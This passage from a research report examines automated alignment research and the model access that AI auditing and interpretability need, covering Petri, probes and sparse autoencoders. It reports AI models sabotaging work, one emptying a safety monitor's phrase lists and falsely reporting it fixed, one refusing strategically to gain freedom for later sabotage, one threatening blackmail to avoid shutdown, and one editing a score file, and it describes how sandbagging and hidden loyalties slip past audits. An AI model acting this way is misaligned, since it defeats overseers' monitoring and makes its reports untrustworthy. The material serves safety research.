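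Training may make the remaining errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, but not necessarily the others. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar effect in the game of Go. A system that trains only against one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but loses badly to a strong player.

An AI may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that gives a file a name from which the model under examination can infer that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Future alignment research may also rest on concepts that people can't understand. Agents can also produce far more work than people can read carefully, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

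### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues also think that a research programme could reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper in it is sound, by treating the papers as more independent than they are. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is, so a favourable result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the ten papers are independent and all favourable, the odds that the model is not scheming rise to 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

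Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming model gets favourable results as often as a safe one. Ten favourable papers are then much easier to explain without a safe model:

P(ten favourable | scheming) / P(ten favourable | not scheming) = 0.9 × (0.4/0.8)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, roughly ninety times the first estimate. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory being false, so a single paper that tested the theory would be more useful than all of them.

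Human researchers also share theories and biases, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI because many copies of an agent have the same weights and training, so their blind spots coincide. They also expect there to be more evidence, and the links within it to be harder to spot. A reader who deals with the volume by having an agent pick out the few most important papers is trusting that agent's judgement about importance.

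The argument shows how automated alignment research could go wrong, but not how often it would. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would help. One team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to catch them. Researchers could also give agents the notes and code from real projects that ended after the agents' training cutoff, then compare how well agents and people continue the work. These experiments would show whether AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human work does.

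### Feedback that more access can't provide

Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory counted against it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, Griffin argues that alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time.

Griffin compares ways of getting feedback by how direct and how safe they are. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to a human body. Capabilities research has sources of feedback that are both fairly direct and fairly safe. It's hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but a good one eventually improves a model's performance on benchmarks. A company that wants economically useful AI can also try it on real work and look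 at the profits, at some financial and legal risk.

The direct way to test whether a superintelligent system is aligned is to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe tests are much less direct. One of the most obvious is to ask human experts whether a piece of research looks good, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI will learn to pass this test without being right. Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find a test in between, and thinks the prospects of automated alignment research largely depend on the answer.

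Suppose an AI that can only give advice proposes a new network design. The design is of little use until somebody trains a model with it, so giving the AI access to compute would help. If the AI instead proposes a reason to trust a future superintelligence, no amount of compute would let anyone test that reason directly and safely. This is partly why an advice-only rule hinders conceptual alignment research less than capabilities research. Experiments on weaker models can supply some indirect evidence, but the AI would need more than advice-only access to run them.

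### Judging the results instead of the reasoning

If people can't reliably judge an AI's reasoning about alignment, they might judge only its results. An agent could invent new training methods, train models with them, and submit the models for safety tests that people understand. *Automation collapse* rejects this workaround.

The essay compares three arrangements. People can write the safety method themselves and let AI fill in details, let AI write the method and check it only through test results, or let AI write the method and then read and check both the method and the arguments for it. The essay claims that the second arrangement turns into one of the other two. To trust the tests, people need a good reason to believe that the agent, research environment and tests together would catch an unsafe model. If they have such a reason, they have in effect written a safety method of their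 own, which needs the same scrutiny as any other. If they don't, they have to go back and understand what the agent did.

The argument allows for automation, which could still make the work much faster. But it implies that human judgement is needed even when an agent has permission to run experiments. If an agent optimises a test, people have to judge whether the test is good enough, just as they have to judge a theory that an adviser writes.

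The essay favours the least automation that will do the job. Simpler arrangements are easier to analyse and secure, and they may work with weaker AI systems, which people could start using earlier and which are less likely to be misaligned. One commenter extended the argument to arrangements in which people check the AI's reasoning, saying that these also need some prior reason to think that a person who accepts the AI's argument has learned something true.

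### Readers as the scarce resource

All of these arguments depend heavily on the people who read the AI's work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that progress depends mainly on overcoming structural barriers and building institutional capacity, which smarter AI doesn't do by itself. It opposes the idea that more capable AI will automatically make alignment research more productive, so that safety keeps pace with danger. Some forecasters who accept that idea expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

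If expert judgement replaces chips in the earlier worked example with a = 0.5, a hundred times as much AI labour only about doubles the output, because the experts can't assess the rest of the AI's work. Giving agents access to every chip a laboratory in this position owns would not improve its conceptual research much. The laboratory would gain more from training additional reviewers or helping each one work faster.

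The need for human review limits some kinds of advice more than others. A proof assistant can check a proof with little human time, so mathematical theory could grow much faster than the number of mathematicians. No equivalent tool exists for checking threat models and safety assessments.

### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual research is hard to evaluate but is fairly hopeful about automating it. He aims for AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, which he thinks is much easier to supervise than a superintelligence. He also expects that people can get that far mostly with the kind of experimental research they already do. They could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to learn which ways of evaluating conceptual research they can trust.

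Some of the experiments he suggests are simple. Researchers could ask physicists from other fields to work out recent results in string theory with help from an AI that hasn't seen them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a given method of AI assistance helps people who miss them at first. They could also ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. In each case the researchers know the right answer, or something close to it, so they can measure how often a method of supervision leads people to wrong answers.

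Most of this needs query access and patient human participants. Carlsmith notes that it would be much more expensive to train separate models on data up to an earlier date, which would provide more "future" events to forecast. His wider programme also includes studying how training changes a model's behaviour, and an agent would need at least bounded-experiment access to do that. So this reply to the weaknesses of advice-only research depends partly on agents that do more than advise.

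Bowkis and colleagues doubt that testing an AI on questions with known answers would be enough. A team may train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that they can't. But unless the team understood generalisation well enough to predict the outcome, it would have to judge the AI's work on the second kind of task to find out whether the skill had carried over. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of a skill failing to carry over, from DeepMind's Sparrow project around 2022. The team had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving allows that better models may generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should rely on this as much as AI companies do.

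Carlsmith would study such a failure. Researchers can train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. He says the approach breaks down if the model is deliberately manipulating the evidence. If it isn't, a long record of successful predictions would be real evidence, although predictions about questions that nobody can check would still be extrapolations.

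### Better supervision

The other hope is to make the hard questions easier to judge. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, often break a large question into smaller ones that people can answer, or have AI systems criticise each other's work. Debate has the problem Barnes found, and current models are also poor at it. Irving said their accuracy decays after a few exchanges, so today's experiments are weak evidence about debates between far more capable systems.

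Safety assessments are also difficult because the small questions may be as fuzzy as the large one. One such question is how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about an ordinary one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, as in the example of the ten papers, and existing methods can't combine them satisfactorily. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a safety engineering technique for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest having an agent periodically design a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large body of work. Researchers would score these by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. Human experts could then check a small number of informative results.

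Resolution's founders want to test ideas with both theory and experiment, because a false idea is less likely to pass both if each exposes different mistakes. They also plan to have models from one company check the work of models from another. That should make a reviewing model less likely to share the mistakes of the model it checks, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The founders say they aren't confident automation will work in time, even with AI that isn't scheming.

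Irving is less pessimistic about AI becoming good at fuzzy tasks. He expects these skills to lag behind mathematics and programming by less than a few years, because companies are collecting enormous amounts of training data on them. Improvement at these tasks would make AI advice more useful but also more persuasive, and people would still need a way to tell when it was wrong.

### Low access and low risk

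An advice-only rule keeps an agent from acting on a laboratory's systems itself. The agent delivers its work as text, which people can read slowly, show to others or ignore. These are large advantages for a laboratory worried about an agent's direct actions.

The remaining risk depends on what people do with the advice. Suppose an AI suggests a faster kernel that contains a mistake. An engineer can find the mistake by comparing the kernel's output with that of the old one. If the engineer misses it, the team may have to repeat a failed training run. The AI needs no more access to write a safety case for a dangerous model than to write the kernel. But Carlsmith contrasts failures like the lost training run with a flaw in such a safety case, after which people may not get to try again.

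A task that requires more access can even require less trust. An agent that trains small models within a fixed budget needs more permissions than one that writes about threat models, but its claims are easier to verify because another team can repeat the experiment. Carlsmith is similarly more optimistic about getting safe experimental or formally checkable work from AI systems that might be scheming than safe conceptual work, because people have better ways to check experiments and formal results. He still finds the idea of using such systems frightening.

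An AI's advice can also influence what other agents run on the cluster. If an AI designs a new measure of honesty and researchers adopt it, agents with large compute budgets may spend months improving models' scores on it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relies on it. The AI that designed the measure may never have had permission to run jobs, so a laboratory that based its scrutiny of work only on the author's permissions would review the measure least carefully.

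## Can AI agents evaluate and audit models without access to their weights?

An evaluation measures something chosen in advance, such as how often a model lies, while an alignment audit searches more widely for bad tendencies that were not specified in advance. AI agents now do much of both, and most of this work only requires talking to the model. The main exceptions are finding behaviour that appears only in rare conditions and abilities that a model conceals. In the experiments so far, training data and fine-tuning have helped more with these than access to the model's internals.

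### How Petri runs an audit

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher begins by writing a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of a situation to test (Anthropic's *Petri*, 2025). In one example, a hospital administrator asks the target (the model under test) to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target can switch off the oversight system, and the researcher wants to know whether it will do so.

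A second model, the auditor, makes up everything else. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools such as a file reader, and plays the administrator. When the target opens a file, the auditor writes the contents. Anthropic also lets the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different, or "prefill" the target's reply by writing the first words of it.

A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript. It picks out important passages, writes a summary, and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as one for deceiving the user. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts and revise their seed instructions.

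None of this requires the target's weights, only query access and a budget. This is a mild form of bounded-experiment access, because the auditor starts its own tests but trains nothing. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several companies. It repeated the runs with five different auditor models, producing 555 transcripts per target. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, comes with over 170 seed instructions. Rival companies can also test each other's models by querying them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their public models.

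Researchers can use the same access for controlled experiments. Anthropic noticed that some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, reported wrongdoing to outsiders, and it varied the scenarios to find out why. Models reported it more often when the company's leaders were involved, and sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean. They seemed to be responding partly to the story's structure.

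Most of Petri's known weaknesses have little to do with its lack of access to weights. Its scenarios contain clues that they are tests, such as outdated dates on messages, and the auditor uses the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users do. Anthropic thinks some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were slightly too favourable because the model could recognise a test. In 2025 the auditor also depended on people for good scenarios. The judges have biases too. For example, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did.

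### Catching a saboteur

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether an audit like this would notice a model working against Anthropic. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A human auditor who didn't know which model was which had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly.

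Petri's overall report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the evidence got lost when Petri combined thousands of them. If 10 transcripts out of 2,100 get the worst possible score of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, too small an increase to notice. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An agent might learn to do the same without any more access to the target.

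These saboteurs were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Making them also took more access than auditing them. The team fine-tuned a version of a production model on records of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, while the auditing agent only had to talk to the resulting models. An agent that built its own test models this way would need frontier-model access.

### What auditors gain from seeing inside a model

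Before these tools existed, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that query access isn't enough. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also change how a model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. With full access, an auditor can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, study the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum, and notes that it suits AI systems because they are easy to question repeatedly.

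Greater access lets auditors use more techniques, but these don't necessarily improve their results. AI agents have made it much easier to test whether a particular tool helps. A human auditor can't repeat a test after learning the answer, but researchers can run the same agent from scratch many times, with and without the tool.

The usual test is the auditing game, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and auditors who don't know the goal try to find it. In July 2025, Anthropic gave this game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. The interpretability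 tools and the data search were key to winning, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument. But the test used only one target model with one hidden goal, and Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent.

A second agent in that project simply held hundreds of conversations with each target and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A third wrote and ran tests for behaviours researchers specified. In 88% of attempts, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

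In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger set of 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to confess. The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. The team ran every pairing of target and tool 16 times.

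| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the target's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from earlier Petri audits | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

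(In text completion, the target continues a piece of text without the usual chat format. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs.)

The three best tools that didn't use the model's internals outperformed all five that did. But the tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. For the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

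The agent often failed to use the useful evidence it had. One target model cheated on programming problems by writing code to fit the test cases. An interpretability tool identified features related to the format of these problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Steering led models to output false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating. When internals did help, simpler methods often helped more. With one interpretability tool, the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, while prefilling with a helper model raised it to 15 of 16.

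The three best tools still require more than an ordinary chat window. The auditor has to be able to write the start of the target's reply (prefilling), make the target speak as the user, or turn off the chat format. Anthropic notes that not every company's interface supports prefilling. A lab could give its own agents all three kinds of access through a service that never reveals the weights, but an outside auditor might have to ask for that access.

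Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a better agent might get more from the internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tried Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake. When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

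The team collected many such cases, then showed Opus a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The tools' output usually included the relevant topics but not how those topics were connected. One tool's descriptions explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

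An auditor with query access could make an edit and observe its effect instead of predicting it. The agent that investigated Gemma did this, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predicting agents from running such experiments and from changing activations, so their result applies only to tools that read a model's internals.

Planted behaviours may make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They retrained 80 published test models with a different method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, because planted behaviours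 may leave clearer traces than natural ones. Damage from planting also can't explain Karvonen and colleagues' result, because their targets had no planted behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes making these tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

### Behaviour that conversation doesn't reveal

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open models a secret loyalty to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when the conditions for it were met.

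The researchers tried five ways of questioning the models, including prefilling. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about. Knowing what kind of user triggered the loyalty wasn't enough. When the auditor had the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level of knowledge, and it couldn't distinguish the loyal models from normal ones without the name.

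Holding more conversations would raise the chance of detection only slowly. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 meets the conditions, and the loyalty then appears 70% of the time. An auditor that holds 2,100 conversations has about a 14% chance of seeing it at least once. A model with such a narrow fault could pass an audit as large as the one that caught Anthropic's saboteurs.

Reading the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although its ratings became less precise. Lamerton and Roger didn't test interpretability tools, so we can't tell whether access to the weights would have helped as well.

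An agent can read training data without access to the model. But the data may include private conversations or trade secrets, so access to it is sensitive too. Reading the data is also of limited use if the model's behaviour doesn't come from anything recognisable in it.

*AI Integrity* (2026) says query access alone is not enough for national security purposes. It recommends auditing training data and running automated tests, including tests of the model's internals, at every checkpoint. An agent that ran all these tests would have lasting access to the internals of unreleased models, which is frontier-model access even if the agent never changes the models.

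### Hidden abilities

Evaluations of what a model can do have a similar problem, because a low score may mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it didn't try. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of people to look for sandbagging in five models. Another team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password.

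The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their activations, and classified one of the five correctly. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

But after fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test, the sandbagging models performed at their full level. Some of the harmless models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A laboratory deciding whether a model is dangerous can often accept that uncertainty, because it mainly needs to know the best the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, though they warn that a password may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

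An agent that fine-tuned a model through a service like Meng and colleagues' would still control an altered copy, which might have dangerous abilities that the original doesn't show.

Refusals can also hide abilities. If a model declines to help with a dangerous task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have helped. Laboratories can avoid this by testing a version without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model. Sheshadri and colleagues used a helpful-only model from Anthropic to write their examples of bad behaviour. An evaluator only needs to query such a model, but letting them do so is much more sensitive than letting them query the public version, because the model will help with almost anything. Training a model to stop refusing isn't a reliable substitute. Taylor and colleagues warn that this training may remove open refusals but leave hidden underperformance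 in place. In their own tests, it didn't bring out the abilities of sandbagging models.

Evaluators may also need to see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an employee's unauthorised request, which an auditor who saw only the reply would have judged to be good behaviour. But its reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the idea that refusing might give it more freedom to do so later. Some companies hide part of this reasoning from customers, which makes Petri's scores for misleading reasoning less reliable. A laboratory can show its agents the full reasoning without giving them the weights. However, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in reasoning models that even the full text didn't explain.

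### What the model under test can reach

An auditing agent can work with very few permissions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models. Its only tool was a calculator that could also query the models, and in the main test it had no access to weights, files or a network. The researchers logged every call and read those in which the agent seemed to be trying to look inside the tool.

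The model under test may need much more access than the auditor. Petri avoids granting that access by having the auditor simulate the tools. In one audit, a saboteur model was told to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for, then reported that the service was working again. The monitor existed only in the auditor's text, but with real tools the same test could have disabled a real one.

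Invented tools don't work for every test. Anthropic says the auditor may struggle to imitate complex software or large calculations, and a target that notices the tools are fake may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluators have to give the target working software, and sometimes a network, to test whether it can break into a computer network or complete a long software project. The target then has real permissions, and it may be a helpful-only model or one that researchers already suspect of sabotage.

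The isolation around such a test has to withstand the target's attempts to get around it, and Meng and colleagues' limits on model use failed in one run. An evaluation can therefore be risky even if the evaluator only writes scenarios and reads transcripts. A laboratory could leave those tasks to an agent and have people decide which machines and networks the target can reach. This would barely limit the agent, because it doesn't use those machines itself.

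## What access does interpretability research need?

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals because the internals are what they study, whereas auditors can often work without them. In the ten-area forecast, compute is only a minor limit on interpretability work. But even the smallest project requires running the model and recording what happens inside it, which developers of closed models rarely let outsiders do.

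### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. It computes a separate activation for every token at each layer. Researchers with only query access can't see any of these activations.

A model's output can leave out much of what its activations contain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Its answers to ordinary coding requests could look unremarkable, but a tool that translates activations into words returned "secretly" and "deliberately" from its activations at the start of a response. The tool returned nothing similar for an unmodified model.

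Researchers need to change activations, not just read them, to learn what they cause. Anthropic asked Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. A tool for reading activations returned "soccer" just before Claude answered "soccer", but that pattern could have been a by-product of a choice made elsewhere in the network. The researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, and Claude answered "rugby". They also asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

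Changing a model's activations can also bring out behaviour that a test misses. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model could blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail, but its activations included patterns for "fake" and "fictional" as it read the scenario. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. An auditor with only query access could only have tried to write a more convincing scenario.

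Interpretability research needs permission to read a model's activations and, for many questions, to alter them while the model runs. Altering them leaves the saved weights unchanged.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their project was about misuse by users, but a probe for deception would need the same access. It takes five steps:

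1. Collect prompts and label each one as an attack or as harmless.
2. Run the prompts through the model and save the activations from one middle layer.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Use different prompts to choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.
5. Apply the classifier to new prompts, using activations that the model computes anyway.

The simplest probe computes

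score = w·x̄ + b

Here x̄ is the average activation over the tokens in the prompt, w is a learned list of numbers, the same length as x̄, and b is a constant. This takes very little arithmetic. Even the more elaborate probes in the study used less than one ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to check every prompt.

Only the second and fifth steps involve Gemini. Kramár and colleagues saved the activations to disk once, then trained their probes on much smaller machines than a production Gemini model needs. An agent could do that research without permission to run Gemini.

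Probes are harder to train for long prompts. Some of the test prompts had around a million tokens, and training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. But simple probes trained only on short prompts did poorly. The averaging probe missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts, probably because a short attack barely changes an average over a million tokens.

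A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns researchers to be careful about drawing conclusions from such information. To train a probe, researchers also need labelled examples of what they are looking for, so probes are little help in finding problems nobody has thought of.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

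A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits activations into features without any labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it with two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

The activation x is a list of n numbers. The first equation turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, and σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation from the few features that are left. W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned in training, which minimises

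‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of non-zero features)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. For a word on a Portuguese tax form, the SAE might use one feature for Portuguese, another for tax documents and a few dozen others.

Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model some texts that activated a feature and some that didn't, and had it write an explanation. They then tested whether a model could use the explanation to pick out the activating texts from a shuffled list. An AI can do this with advice-only access because it needs only excerpts of text.

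Testing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) itself takes more access, because researchers have to intervene while the model runs. They replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, then measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### From millions of features to a thousand prompts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used SAEs to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. If alignment depended on a complete list of features, interpretability would be among the most compute-intensive kinds of AI research.

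Since then, researchers have built useful tools with far fewer resources. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2025) then built Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of activations, roughly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

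The storage is so large because activations take up far more space than text. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the token it belongs to is usually only a few letters long. Tools that connect several layers need even more resources. McDougall and colleagues explain that the parameter count of these tools grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers quadruples the parameters. They trained tools that cover every layer only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and one billion weights.

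Neither release disproves the 2024 estimate, because neither was an attempt to find every feature. McDougall and colleagues say that SAEs miss some features that larger SAEs capture, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much smaller tool, the Jacobian lens, which it had used for the sport and spider experiments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it for each layer as

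J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_layer

The Jacobian, J, measures how a small change in one layer's activation would affect the model's final activations, at that token and later ones. Anthropic averages it over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

The table compares the three tools for one layer of a model the size of Gemma 2 9B. The sizes follow from the formulas.

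| Tool | What researchers build it from | Numbers in the finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | Activations from labelled prompts | About 3,600 |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients from 1,000 prompts | About 13 million |
| SAE with 131,072 features | Activations from at least 4 billion tokens | About 940 million |

The Jacobian lens needs fewer resources partly because it only finds concepts that the model can express in a single token. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the patterns it picks out make up less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to Anthropic. Anthropic still found the lens informative enough to use on material from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model edited a score file to make a system's performance look better, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model wrote the false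 values.

Building the lens takes little data, but it requires gradients (the derivatives in the formula), which a computer calculates by working backwards through the weights. Saved activations aren't enough, so a laboratory that wants agents to use the lens without access to the weights has to build it for them.

### What agents have done with a model's internals

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes. They gave it a simple program for an attention probe, which learns which tokens to give more weight. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote the program, keeping versions that scored well, and tried about 2,500 designs. The best design closed about half the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe, as measured by the error metric used in the search.

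The gain was smaller on the study's final measure, where error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. Two designs by the human researchers had errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, and these differences are too small to show which design is best. The largest improvement was on attacks in long prompts, where the share missed fell from 88% to 5%, partly because the scores AlphaEvolve received during the search included long prompts.

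The search also took a lot of work from the researchers. Some early gains came from lucky random starting values, so the team scored each design several times. In a related search for prompts that get past a monitor, some candidates did well by exploiting a mistake in the scoring, which the team then fixed. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small search, checking measures that the AI isn't optimising, and correcting the setup before running a larger one. They think such searches suit safety problems that researchers can reduce to one or a few numbers.

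*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a less mechanical task. Each agent had to find the one feature, out of 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, that best matched a concept such as Portuguese. It couldn't see the weights, but it could send up to 64 texts at a time to an interface, which returned the features that responded most strongly, or the strengths and ranks of features it asked about. A careful agent would send texts in Portuguese along with English texts about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic instead of the language.

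The researchers tested ten agents on 20 concepts. The agents' best score for telling a concept apart from similar texts was 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The agents did much worse when the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model towards the concept, with a best score of 31.5 against 57.8 for the experts' features. These steering scores correspond to increases of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on a 4-point scale of how relevant the output was to the concept.

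Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their measurements. The interface may also explain part of the gap between agents and experts, because it didn't let agents steer the model before submitting an answer. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering examples. Letting the agents try steering first would show how much of the gap is due to access.

Judging this kind of work is difficult too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that designs its own experiments to explain what each component of a model does. Its explanations appeared to agree with those of human researchers, but closer examination revealed problems with evaluating such systems. For instance, an agent might match a published explanation because it had read it, and more access to the model being studied wouldn't reveal whether that had happened.

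### Working on open-weight models

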